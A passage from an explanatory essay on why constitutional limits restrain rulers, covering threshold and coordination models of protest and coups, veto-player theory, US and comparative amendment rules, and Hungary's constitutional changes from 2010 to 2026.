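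So far each group has acted as one person. For a single citizen among millions, a chance of success above one-third is necessary but not sufficient to make protesting worthwhile, since the protest will probably succeed or fail whatever she does. If her presence raises the chance of success by one in 100,000, it saves her from losing 0.00003 on average, but she loses 1 by taking part. With these numbers, she is better off staying at home even if she is sure the others will win.

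Yet people do join protests. Some feel they ought to do their part, whatever difference it makes. The risk to each person also falls as a crowd grows, because the police can arrest only so many. This makes one person's decision depend on how many others have already joined.

### Thresholds and sudden changes

The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model on this dependence in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group she would have to see join before she did. At that point, the advantages of joining begin to outweigh the disadvantages for her. He also means the model to cover other choices between two options, such as whether to strike or whether to walk out of a boring lecture.

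He imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 has now seen one person act, so he joins. That brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 take part.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but the riot ends with one rioter because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical.

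If r is the share of people acting now, the share acting at the next step is F(r), the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considers crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread, is 12, the formula gives about 4 people in 100 acting. If it is 13, nearly all of them act. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, but the second has slightly more people with thresholds low enough to start the process.

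Real people don't follow their thresholds this strictly, which may make crowds easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour made the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. In the crowd that stalled, two people have a threshold of 2. If each has a 5 per cent chance every minute of joining when only one person has joined, one of them will more likely than not have done so within seven minutes. The other then follows, and so do the remaining 97, so Granovetter's single missing person matters much less when the crowd has time for such mistakes.

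Officials deciding whether to carry out an unlawful order face a similar choice. Officials in two ministries could hold almost the same opinions, yet those in one might refuse together while those in the other obeyed. A survey of how strongly officials support the constitution would not show which ministry would refuse, because that depends on whether enough of them will refuse before others do. A ruler may therefore need to remove only the few who would refuse first.

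### Kuran and the revolutions of 1989

People in Granovetter's square can see who has joined, but not one another's thresholds. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) builds a theory of revolution on this. He argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. A government that appears unshakeable can then lose its support when the opposition comes to look slightly larger, even if the event that caused the change was unimportant in itself.

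Kuran applied the theory to eastern Europe in *Now out of never*. Preference falsification had kept the communist governments stable, since each citizen saw others complying and concluded that resistance was hopeless. It also made those governments vulnerable, because much of the compliance would end once people stopped being afraid. Even afterwards it was hard to tell what people had thought, since many who joined the opposition late claimed to have been opponents all along.

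Events in 1989 moved quickly enough to fit this account. The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* describes large marches in Hungary in the spring and a stunning election victory for the Polish trade union Solidarity in the summer. East Germans broke open the Berlin Wall on 9 November. Students demonstrated in Prague little more than a week later, and one-party rule in Czechoslovakia was over by the end of the month.

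The order of events does not prove that each crowd encouraged the next. People in all these countries were also learning that Soviet troops would probably not intervene the way they had in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. That made protest seem less dangerous everywhere at about the same time.

Historians also disagree about whose behaviour mattered most. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the historian Stephen Kotkin argues that, except in Poland, the communist establishment brought down its own system and the opposition's role is largely fiction. He compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that collapsed in a bank run. The reviewer finds the argument stridently revisionist and thinks it spoils an otherwise interesting book.

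Kotkin's comparison still involves coordination. Depositors in a bank run withdraw their money because they expect others to. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* reports that the economist Thomas Schelling, who developed a similar model at about the same time as Granovetter, listed bank runs and political revolutions among its applications. The dispute is over whether those who stopped cooperating were mainly citizens in the streets or officials who no longer expected the system to last. If they were mainly officials, far fewer people had to act.

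Kuran's theory also has the weakness that it explains surprises best after they have happened. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* turned the theory into a computer simulation to study what makes sudden collapses more or less likely, in particular how much citizens know about the state of the whole system. The simulation produced rare, sweeping collapses like those in real politics, though only after refinements that the study calls reasonable but crucial. This shows that the theory can generate the right pattern, but not that the process it describes caused the events of 1989.

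Constitutional restraints can fail in the same way. Suppose judges and officials obey a supreme court mainly because they expect one another to. If a president ignores one ruling and faces no consequences, each of them has reason to expect less obedience next time. The court could lose its authority within months, even if it had looked secure for a century and few people had changed their opinion of it.

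### Coups as coordination among officers

Soldiers face this problem during a coup. An officer who hears that tanks have surrounded the presidential palace has to choose a side or wait. He may prefer one side, but he will be in serious trouble if he joins the losing one, and he would rather not fight other soldiers. His choice therefore depends largely on what he thinks other officers will do.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh tested this account in *Seizing Power* (2014). He assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, interviewed coup participants for about 300 hours, and closely studied particular cases, mainly Ghana's many coups and the failed Soviet attempt of 1991. His main finding is that coups tend to succeed when the plotters can convince the rest of the army that they have already won, and that this impression often matters more than the forces each side has.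 This is why plotters hurry to seize the radio station and broadcast as though they were the government.

The statistics alone cannot establish this, because plotters with strong support in the army also find it easier to capture a radio station. The case studies help because they trace what officers knew when they chose a side, but they rely partly on the memories of people who had reasons to tell the story in their own favour.

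Singh's account implies that a president who wants to stay in power unlawfully has an advantage. She already controls the broadcaster and the normal chain of command, so officers will tend to expect others to obey her. But the number of people needed to stop her may be quite small. If a few dozen commanders of important units refuse openly and early, the rest may decide that she is going to lose.

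### Which rule people settle on

Coordination can explain why a rule lasts once people follow it, but it would explain the opposite rule just as well. Driving on the left is as stable as driving on the right. In the two-group game, A and B can defend each other's rights, or B can help the ruler exploit A, and either arrangement can last indefinitely. Eastern Europeans kept communist governments in power for decades partly because each expected the others to comply. Someone who knew only that people want to do what others do could not have predicted any of these outcomes.

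The usual explanation comes from Schelling, who asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station. It was no better than hundreds of other places, except that it stood out, and each person could expect the other to notice that. Such a choice became known as a focal point, and a written limit of two terms can work the same way. Citizens might disagree about how long a president should serve, but the number in the constitution is the obvious one to defend.

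Focal points answer part of the objection. They explain why a precise and familiar text has an advantage over a vague principle, and why a ruler who wants to break a rule often claims to be interpreting it. If half the country believes that her second term did not count because a new constitution came into force in the middle of it, people can no longer use the term limit to agree on when to resist.

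Constitutions work less well where people have no shared history of following them. Calvert and Johnson, in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, discuss eastern Europe after communism. The sociologist Claus Offe thought the central problem there was that everything was open to change at once, so reformers had no fixed points to rely on. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe two decades of largely failed efforts to build the rule of law in poor countries and countries in transition. They object to treating law as simply whatever a stable government can enforce. Foreign advisers who help draft a constitution cannot make people expect others to defend it.

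This reasoning can also become circular. If we call a rule focal because people rallied to it, we can't then explain why they rallied by saying it was focal. To test the idea fairly, we would identify which rules stand out before a crisis begins, and then see which ones people defend.

A focal rule can also fall out of use. In *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown*, Marletta proposes that a constitution breaks down when political actors come to believe they would do better by ignoring it, at which point it stops coordinating them. Marletta describes this as a rational exit from an implicit contract, but Hardin rejects the comparison to a contract. In Hardin's view, whether people still expect one another to follow the rules matters more than whether anyone has broken an agreement.

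### Why resistance hurts a ruler

All the explanations in this section assume that a ruler suffers when enough people resist her. In the game with two groups, this loss is the −5 in the cell where both resist. Let s be the probability that both will resist. If the ruler takes A's property, she gains 3 with probability 1 − s and loses 5 with probability s. She does better by respecting A's property when 5s is greater than 3(1 − s), or s is greater than three-eighths.

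Suppose instead that she can replace whatever A and B withhold, but loses 2 by doing so. If both resist, she now gains 3 and loses 2, which leaves her ahead by 1, so she will seize the property even if she is certain that both will resist. They can foresee that resistance will fail, so they will probably not attempt it, and an observer might mistake their silence for consent. A clear constitution and perfect trust between the two groups would not change this outcome.

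The assumption is that a ruler would lose more by doing without the people who resist than she would gain by breaking the rule. This usually holds because those people provide labour, taxes, votes or armed force that she cannot easily get elsewhere. A crowd can also hurt her directly by storming her palace, but she can usually stop it if her soldiers will fire on it, so she then depends on the soldiers. The cheaper and more reliable the substitutes for these people are, whether mercenaries, oil revenue or advanced AI, the weaker the assumption becomes.

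The economist Roger Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains why a ruler might want his supporters to be able to bring him down. He considers leaders who compete for power and have to recruit supporters by promising rewards. Once a leader has won, he is tempted not to pay. Potential supporters expect this, so a leader whom nobody can hold to account will attract only limited support. He can attract more by gathering his supporters into a court, where they will learn if he cheats one of them and can all desert him together.

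This is one of the strongest arguments that power itself creates constitutional limits, since the leader accepts a restraint because it helps him win. But he accepts it only while he needs people to fight for him. A leader who has beaten his rivals and expects no new ones would have much less reason to keep the court.

A ruler who needs other people may still be unrestrained if she can deal with them one at a time. Bandeira (2024) points out that constitutional limits often depend on enforcers who have their own interests and can be bribed or threatened by a powerful leader. In the game with two groups, a payment of 1 to B doubled the highest chance of future harm at which B would still help A.

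A private owner, by contrast, has no subjects whose obedience he could lose. He is more like one of the groups in Weingast's game, and he too relies on the government for protection. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk, 2019) describes how hard it is for elites, as a group, to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline members who break ranks. Other owners may therefore side with the government against an owner who ignores the law. They can restrain him by refusing to trade with him or lend to him, if he still needs their goods or money.

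## Veto points and constitutional amendment thresholds

Constitutions contain rules that let a few people block a change at little risk to themselves. By contrast, officials who defy a president risk their jobs, and lenders and suppliers who refuse to deal with an owner have to act together and may lose money. These blocking rules restrain a head of government when she needs the law changed. How much they restrain her depends on who can block the change and how much she can do without changing the law.

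### Tsebelis's veto players

The political scientist Tsebelis (1995) defined a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Some veto players, such as a president or a chamber of parliament, get their position from a constitution. Others are political parties, such as the partners in a coalition. British-style government by a single party has only one veto player, while coalitions and presidential or federal systems have several. Scholars had compared presidential with parliamentary systems and two-party with multiparty systems in separate debates, and Tsebelis later explained that he wanted one framework to cover them all.

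The simplest version of the theory places every policy on a line, such as the number of days the police may hold a suspect without charge. Suppose three veto players want limits of 2, 5 and 8 days, and each prefers whichever limit is closer to her own. If the current limit is 4 days, the player who wants 5 would accept any limit between 4 and 6.

| Limit the player wants | Would accept instead of 4 days | Would accept instead of 10 days |
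|---|---|---|
| 2 days | between 0 and 4 | anything below 10 |
| 5 days | between 4 and 6 | between 0 and 10 |
| 8 days | between 4 and 12 | between 6 and 10 |

If the present limit is 4 days, nobody can change it, because the player who wants 2 days would accept only a lower limit and the others only a higher one. If the limit is 10 days, all three want to lower it. The player who wants 8 days accepts the narrowest range of changes, so the new limit can be anywhere between 6 and 10. Tsebelis calls the set of changes that every veto player would accept the winset of the status quo. The outcome within that range depends on who proposes it. If the player who wants 2 days can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, she will propose slightly more than 6.

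With these three players, no limit from 2 to 8 days can be changed. How far apart the players' preferences are can matter more than how many players there are. Three players who want 4, 5 and 6 days protect only limits from 4 to 6, while two players who want 1 and 9 days protect every limit from 1 to 9. If a fourth player who wanted 6 days joined the original three, the same limits would be protected, because he would agree to any change that the others all accept. If he wanted 11 days instead, even the limit of 10 would be impossible to change.

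Counting the institutions in a constitution can exaggerate the checks on a ruler. Suppose a president and her party's leaders in both chambers want the same new law. Three institutions have to agree to it, but they restrain her no more than one would. If she can choose who sits in a chamber, she gains nothing by abolishing it.

According to Tsebelis, policy is also easier to change when the members of each collective veto player disagree among themselves. When a law has several parts, someone who wants to change it can win over different members of a divided chamber with different concessions. This reasoning assumes that the chamber decides by simple majority.

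When a constitutional amendment needs more than a simple majority, division among legislators can block it. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, Tsebelis imagines seven legislators who want policies 1 to 7 on a line. If five of them must agree to an amendment, they cannot change a policy that lies anywhere from 3 to 5. If the policy is at 3, for instance, only the four legislators who want 4 or more would vote to move it up. If six must agree, the protected range widens to 2 through 6. Either rule would protect a much smaller range if the seven wanted nearly the same policy.

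Veto players restrain a ruler who needs a new law, but the theory also shows that deadlock among them can protect a ruler who acts without one. Suppose the limit is 4 days, and the president raises it to 7 by an order that stands unless all three veto players pass a law against it. The players who want 2 and 5 days would vote to go back to 4. The player who wants 8 prefers 7 to 4, so he refuses, and the order stands.

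The pure version of the theory, as Ganghof and Schulze describe it in *Institutionen und Vetospieler*, assumes that every player has complete information and cares only about how close policy comes to what he wants. It leaves out the legislator who votes for a law because the president has bribed him or threatened his family, which is a large omission when the ruler has great wealth or a secret police force.

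### Immergut's veto points

Immergut's *The rules of the game* looks at the stages of a decision and asks where opponents can stop a proposal, whereas Tsebelis starts from the people who must agree to it. Immergut compares the politics of national health insurance in France, Switzerland and Sweden, and finds that doctors' influence depended on where the political system gave them an opening. Many scholars had thought that doctors' expertise and organisation allowed them to block reforms almost anywhere.

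In Switzerland, opponents of a law could force a referendum by collecting signatures, so even the threat of one gave doctors a strong position. In Sweden, parliament usually approved what the government had already decided, which left doctors nowhere to appeal. In France before 1958, governments relied on shifting majorities, and doctors could find enough sympathetic members of parliament to defeat a bill. The constitution of 1958 then let the government make many rules by decree, so doctors could no longer block those rules in parliament, even though they were no less organised than before.

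A veto point restrains a ruler only if someone who disagrees with her controls it, and only while decisions have to pass through it. The French case shows that a new constitution can route decisions around it. Veto points are one reason Pierson thinks politics is biased towards the status quo.

Veto points restrain a president when she needs new powers and cannot get them through the legislature, but they can favour a private owner of AI, who may only want the legislature to do nothing. If existing law barely regulates what he does with AI, each additional veto point gives him another place to stop a bill that would regulate him, and he may need to persuade only one committee or one chamber.

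### Article V and the smallest blocking minority

Under Article V of the United States Constitution, two thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment. Two thirds of the states can also ask Congress to call a convention to propose one, though no convention has ever been called this way. Three quarters of the states, or 38 of 50, must then ratify the proposal, so any 13 states can block it by doing nothing. The president has no formal role and cannot veto or adopt an amendment.

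The 13 states with the fewest people are Wyoming, Vermont, Alaska, North Dakota, South Dakota, Delaware, Montana, Rhode Island, Maine, New Hampshire, Hawaii, West Virginia and Idaho. In the 2020 census they had about 14.6 million of the 50 states' 330.8 million residents. States with 4.4 per cent of the population could therefore block an amendment that all the others wanted.

The legislators who object can represent even fewer people. If they represent only half the people in each of the 13 states, they represent 2.2 per cent of the country. Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments* quotes Justice Antonin Scalia as saying he had once calculated the figure at under 2 per cent. "It ought to be hard, but not that hard," he said. The minimum can fall further because one chamber of a state's legislature can block ratification there. A party that won half the votes in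 half of a chamber's equal-sized districts could control about half its seats with a quarter of the votes. The minimum would then be about 1.1 per cent.

These figures are minimums, and real opposition would probably represent many more people. Vermont and Hawaii seldom agree with Wyoming and Idaho, so an amendment that all four opposed would probably have opponents elsewhere too. Conversely, the 38 least populous states, with about 40 per cent of the population, could ratify an amendment that the 12 most populous opposed, provided that two thirds of the House and Senate had proposed it.

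If everyone votes, it takes 34 senators or 146 House members to block a constitutional amendment in Congress. Blocking ratification by the states takes a few hundred state legislators.

### Whether hard rules lead to fewer amendments

The difficulty of a procedure on paper may be a poor guide to how often people use it. The legal scholar Richard Albert, in *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, divides the history of the US Constitution into three equal periods. The states ratified 15 amendments in the first (including the ten in the Bill of Rights, which they ratified together), seven in the second and five in the third. The amendment thresholds stayed the same, so they cannot explain the decline by themselves. Under Tsebelis's theory, a growing distance between the parties would explain it. A habit of getting constitutional change from the courts would also explain it.

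*Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (Lutz 1994) is the best-known attempt to measure how amendment rules affect the frequency of amendments. Donald Lutz, a political scientist, examined every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 American states since 1776 and checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. He built an index of each procedure's difficulty and compared it with the number of amendments per year. Longer constitutions had more amendments, and constitutions with harder procedures had fewer. An equation combining length and difficulty gave rates close to the real ones. The United States, with 27 amendments since 1789, or about one every nine years, had one of the most difficult procedures on the index.

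Tom Ginsburg and James Melton questioned this finding in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014). They thought the evidence that the US Constitution is the world's hardest to amend was weaker than most people assumed, and that earlier measures of difficulty had several problems. In their analysis of 790 present and past constitutions, features of the formal amendment rule had no statistically significant effect on the amendment rate, and some appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect.

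A better predictor was what Ginsburg and Melton call amendment culture, the shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable. They could not survey those attitudes across two centuries, so they measured amendment culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. A country that had amended its constitution every other year would probably keep doing so under the next one, whatever majority the new text required.

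Ginsburg and Melton's measure separates culture from rules less cleanly than it seems to. Countries often keep the same amendment procedure when they replace a constitution. If a country's procedure was easy under both constitutions, its amendment rate under the old one partly reflects the procedure, and the study would count that effect as culture. The result still persuaded many researchers. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis's reply to Ginsburg and Melton, quotes several who, because of that result, stopped using formal rules to measure how hard a constitution is to amend.

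Tsebelis argues in his reply that the rules do matter, but that an average would not reveal how. A low threshold lets people amend a constitution often, but they may not want to. Among countries with easy procedures, some should therefore amend often and others hardly at all, while countries with hard procedures should all make few important amendments. A statistical test for a steady fall in amendments as difficulty rises could miss this pattern.

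Tsebelis's version of the question is more useful for understanding what restrains a ruler. Suppose one country lets a simple majority of legislators amend its constitution and another requires three quarters. If everyone is content, neither country passes an amendment in twenty years, so their amendment rates are the same. Then, in each country, a president whose party has 60 per cent of the seats asks for an unlimited term. On a party-line vote, the amendment passes under the simple majority rule and fails under the three-quarters rule. Ginsburg and Melton's result shows that thresholds are poor predictors of how many amendments a country will pass, but a threshold can still stop a particular one.

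### How long constitutions last

People can also escape a hard amendment procedure by replacing the whole constitution. In an interview with Leviton in *Made to Be Broken*, Albert cites a study by Ginsburg, Melton and Zachary Elkins, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). He says it found that constitutions last about 19 years on average, including some that lasted a month, and that the average in democracies is 43 years.

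Those averages don't show whether democracy makes constitutions last or whether stable countries are more likely to have both democracy and lasting constitutions. They do suggest that a typical constitution lasts for less time than a long-lived ruler might stay in power. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are reasonably easy to amend, because people can adapt them without starting again. A very high amendment threshold may therefore protect each clause while the constitution is in force but make the whole constitution less likely to survive.

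Albert's example of an extreme case is the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which John Locke helped write in 1669 for the English colony. Its drafters meant it to establish a feudal order and last forever, and they provided no way to amend it, but it was gone within a few decades.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Hungary's governing parties have been able to amend the constitution without opposition votes. Parliament has a single chamber, and two thirds of its members can amend any clause in one vote. Toka (2019) points out that a single party hardly ever wins two thirds of the seats outside authoritarian regimes. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won that share four times in a row with its small ally KDNP, and its opponents then won two thirds themselves.

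| Election | Winner | Share of the party-list vote | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 71% |

Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament with a little over half the vote in 2010 and 2022, and with less than half in 2014 and 2018. It won in 2010 under the old election law and then wrote a new one. In 2014 its share of the vote fell to 44.5 per cent, but its share of the seats fell by only 1.3 percentage points, according to Good Authority's *The 2014 Hungarian parliamentary elections, or how to craft a constitutional majority*.

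Under the new law, voters elect 106 of the 199 members in districts where the candidate with the most votes wins, and the rest from party lists. A party that leads by a moderate margin almost everywhere can win nearly every district. Scheppele reports in *How Viktor Orbán Wins* that Fidesz took 83 per cent of the districts in 2022 with 54 per cent of the list vote. The law also gives the winning party extra credit towards list seats for votes its district candidates did not need.

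A two-thirds rule normally forces a government to win over some of its opponents. Once Fidesz held two thirds of parliament by itself, the government was the only veto player, and the rule required no more agreement than a simple majority would have. The previous constitution also required four fifths of parliament to approve the rules for drafting a new one, but two thirds could repeal that clause. Fidesz repealed it in 2010 and adopted its own constitution the next year. A higher threshold adds protection only if the clause that sets it is just as hard to repeal.

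The two-thirds rule did stop Orbán once. Fidesz and its ally won exactly the 133 seats they needed in 2014, but lost two in by-elections the following year. In November 2016 Orbán proposed an amendment against the settlement of migrants, which failed with 131 votes. He had to wait until the 2018 election gave him 133 seats again. Opposition members blocked the amendment by withholding their votes, and nobody had to protest or disobey.

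Fidesz used its majorities to limit what later governments could do. Its constitution reserved around 35 areas, from taxation to family policy, for "cardinal laws", which parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote. *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) describes how the party also gave long terms to the heads of courts and oversight bodies. *Explaining Eastern Europe* reports that before the 2018 election the speaker of parliament, László Kövér, predicted that four more years in power would make many of the party's changes irreversible.

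The Fiscal Council was among the strongest of these protections. CMS's *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* explains that parliament could not adopt a budget without the approval of the Council's three members. The Council could refuse if public debt was above half of national income and the budget would increase it. If parliament had no budget by the end of March, the president could dissolve it. Public debt was around 75 per cent of national income in 2026, so three council members and a president whom Fidesz had chosen might have brought down a new government within a year.

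In April 2026 Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, defeated Fidesz. Tisza won 53.18 per cent of the list vote and 141 seats, while Fidesz won 38.61 per cent and 52 seats (Daily News Hungary, *Hungary election 2026*, 2026). In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (2026), the legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski calls the result a mirror image of 2022 with the parties' names exchanged. The electoral law that had inflated Fidesz's majorities now gave Tisza enough seats to undo what Fidesz had done with them.

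Tisza used that power quickly. In June parliament barred anyone from serving more than eight years as prime minister, counting past terms, which excluded Orbán. On 13 July it passed the 17th amendment to the constitution by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the vote. The amendment ended President Tamás Sulyok's term, abolished the Fiscal Council's veto and removed subjects such as taxation and public finances from the cardinal laws. It also restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, so four of the 15, including the court's president, lost their seats, as OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026) reports.

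Sulyok tried to resist by asking the Constitutional Court in June to review any law aimed at removing one particular person. Seven judges withdrew because they were personally involved, leaving too few to hear the request, according to Adevărul's *Parlamentul ungar votează demiterea președintelui numit în timpul guvernării Viktor Orbán*. Even if Sulyok had sent the court the finished amendment, it could only have checked whether parliament had followed the correct procedure. He signed the amendment, saying he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026).

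The rules that Fidesz had entrenched could restrain a government with a simple majority but not one with two thirds. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have had 132 and could not have removed the president by amendment, changed the cardinal laws or abolished the Council's veto without help from another party. Fidesz's arrangements had not become too difficult for any government to undo, and a few seats determined whether Tisza was stuck with them or could repeal them in three months.

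Some of Orbán's influence did not depend on the constitution. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) warns that, despite the supermajority, opponents can still block change, and that Magyar inherited compromised institutions and little money. Officials who learned to defer to one party may keep doing so after parliament changes the law.

The constitution's threshold does not now restrain Magyar's government either. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objects that the plan to remove the president and the head of the court lacked due process, and compares it to the methods of the Fidesz era. Gizińska adds that any later government with two thirds of the seats could cite the precedent. Supporters reply that several of the changes, such as letting the Constitutional Court review budgets and taxes again, reduce the government's own power.

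Hungary's government still faces other restraints. It wants the European Union to release €16.4 billion in frozen funds, which the EU has tied to reforms that strengthen the rule of law. The government has also heard from the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe and was due to discuss Hungary on 11 and 12 December 2026. Its recommendations are not legally binding, so they matter only if Magyar, voters or the EU act on them.

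On 2 December Magyar announced a bill setting out how to draft a new constitution, according to *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He had said earlier that voters would have to ratify the new text in a referendum, as HotNews.ro's *Peter Magyar promite o nouă Constituție și o nouă lege electorală* reported. This would make voters a second veto player in adopting the constitution. Whether they also had to approve later amendments would determine how much the constitution restrained the next party to win two thirds of the seats.

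### Getting round a threshold

A ruler who cannot reach the threshold may find another procedure. In 1962 President Charles de Gaulle wanted French voters to elect the president directly, which required a constitutional amendment. The usual procedure required approval by both houses of parliament, where he expected to lose. He instead called a referendum under an article that most legal experts thought did not allow amendments. About 62 per cent of voters approved the change. The Constitutional Council then decided that it had no authority to review a law that the people had adopted directly, and the change still stands.

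Courts can also change what a constitution means without changing its text. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* notes that many American scholars think new rules of supreme law can emerge and become entrenched without a formal amendment. In 1937, for example, the US Supreme Court began to accept much wider federal regulation of the economy without any amendment to the clauses it was interpreting. A formal amendment needs the approval of 38 states, but five of the nine justices can give an old clause a new meaning. A president with a friendly Senate can appoint those justices as seats fall vacant.

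Courts can reinterpret even a precise rule, such as a two-term limit. In February 2016, Bolivian voters narrowly rejected an amendment that would have let President Evo Morales run again. The amendment threshold had worked as intended, but in November 2017 a handful of judges on the country's constitutional court made it irrelevant by ruling that the term limit violated his human rights, and he ran in 2019.

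Emergency powers let a ruler act before the legal questions are settled. Most constitutions allow the government to suspend some rules during a war or a disaster, because a legislature may be too slow. The safeguard is that someone else can end the emergency, as South Korea's legislature did within hours in December 2024. If no one ends it, a temporary exception can have the same effect as a constitutional amendment.

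The German constitution of 1919 failed in this way. After a fire at the parliament building in February 1933, President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended basic rights, and the police used it to arrest Communist members of parliament. In March Hitler asked parliament for the power to make laws without it, which required two thirds of the votes. The bill passed by 444 to 94, with none of the 81 Communist members able to attend.

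Even if every Communist and Social Democrat had been there to vote no, they would have made up only 31 per cent of the members, too few to block the bill. The Catholic Centre Party could have supplied the missing votes, but it supported the bill after Hitler made it promises, while Nazi stormtroopers threatened members in and around the building. Despite this intimidation, the vote formally met the threshold.

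A ruler can also ignore the rule. In 1861, early in the American Civil War, President Lincoln authorised commanders to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention. The army then arrested a Maryland man named John Merryman and held him without charge. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the officer holding Merryman to produce him. The officer refused, and guards at the fort turned away the marshal Taney sent. Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus. He wrote that he had done all he could against a force too strong for him, and sent his opinion to Lincoln, who did not comply.

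Lincoln had an argument for suspending habeas corpus, since the Constitution permits suspension during a rebellion and does not specify who may order it. Congress authorised it by law two years later. Before then, however, a judge had declared a detention under Lincoln's suspension unlawful, and the detention continued because soldiers obeyed the president.

### What a threshold leaves to others

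Suppose a US president near the end of her second term asks Congress to propose an amendment allowing a third, and the proposal fails in the Senate by one vote. By itself, the amendment threshold can only keep the old text in force, so that nothing the president does can make a third term legally valid.

If a president runs for office when the constitution bars her, other people have to enforce the bar. State officials have to leave her name off the ballot, and judges have to reject her lawyers' arguments. If she stays in the White House after her term ends, officials and soldiers have to obey her successor, and banks have to stop honouring payments she authorises.

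Legal validity still has its own effect where people care about it. Sulyok thought the amendment removing him violated the rule of law, but he signed it and left because parliament had passed it by the correct procedure. If Tisza had been one vote short and had declared him removed anyway, he could have stayed, and officials would have had a clear legal reason to keep dealing with him.

An AI workforce would not change how hard it is to win the votes for a constitutional amendment, but it would give a head of government less reason to seek them, unless her AI systems were designed to obey the law.

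A private owner holds no public office, so he has no legislative seat from which to propose an amendment and no constitutional term limit. The laws that bind him stay valid until legislators repeal them, and veto points can make repeal difficult even if he spends heavily on lobbying. He too can break those laws without changing them, and then a regulator has to bring a case, a court has to rule against him, and officials have to collect the fine or close the site.

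## Whether institutions restrain the powerful or reflect their power

A regulator who fines a company owner may be following the law, or she may be siding with a government that is stronger than he is. An observer cannot tell which when the law requires what the government wants. Explanations of institutional inertia based on investments, coordination and veto points all assume that rules themselves have some power to restrain people. A rival explanation is that powerful people write the rules, defend those that favour them and break or repeal the rest, so a rule seems to restrain someone only when others have the power to stop him anyway.

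### Rules that winners impose on losers

Economists often explain institutions as cooperation for mutual benefit. An employer and a worker agree on pay and supervision because both gain, and either can walk away from a bad offer. Moe objects in *Power and Political Institutions* that people who lose in politics cannot walk away without leaving the country. A legislative majority can create an agency that makes the minority worse off, and the police will enforce the agency's decisions. The winners cooperate with one another partly to impose their wishes on everyone else.

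In theory, the losers from a policy could pay the winners to give it up. Suppose a tariff would bring steel firms 10 million and cost steel buyers 15 million. If the buyers paid the firms 12 million to drop the proposal, both would do better than under the tariff. Moe thinks such bargains rarely happen, because it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree on shares and enforce the deal. Even if this bargain succeeded, the buyers would be 12 million worse off than before anyone proposed a tariff.

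Moe also disputes North and Weingast's well-known account of England after 1688. They had argued that limits on the monarchy benefited both kings and lenders, because lenders would trust a king who could not refuse to repay them. Moe points out that the kings fiercely resisted these limits, and that it took violence and revolution to settle the matter.

Thelen (2013) lists four explanations of why institutions last, which the sociologist James Mahoney distinguished. People may keep an institution because they benefit from it (the utilitarian explanation), because it serves some larger system (functional), because a powerful group defends it (power-based), or because they think it is right (legitimation). In the power-based explanation, an institution can survive even when most people want to abolish it, as long as the group it favours is strong enough to protect it. The institution may also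 make that group stronger.

Thelen adds Arthur Stinchcombe's point that the forces that created an institution need not be the ones that sustain it. This matters for Moe's argument too, because he observes that American lawmaking has so many veto points that it may take a strong coalition to create an agency, but a weaker or entirely different one can protect it. The power of the agency's creators then explains why it exists, but the agency can outlast that power.

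### Przeworski's basketball game

Przeworski, in *The Last Instance*, imagines a basketball game with an impartial referee and rules that treat everyone equally. The players on one team are seven feet tall and those on the other barely exceed five, so height decides the result. Lowering the basket the short team shoots at would offset the difference, but the tall players choose the rules and won't agree to it. Przeworski concludes that institutions last only if they reflect the distribution of power in a society.

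*Institutions Matter?* (Przeworski 2004) argues that if only institutions that keep the powerful in power can survive, those institutions have no independent effect. This makes it hard to measure what institutions do, because researchers who compare countries with different institutions may actually be comparing the conditions that allowed each institution to survive.

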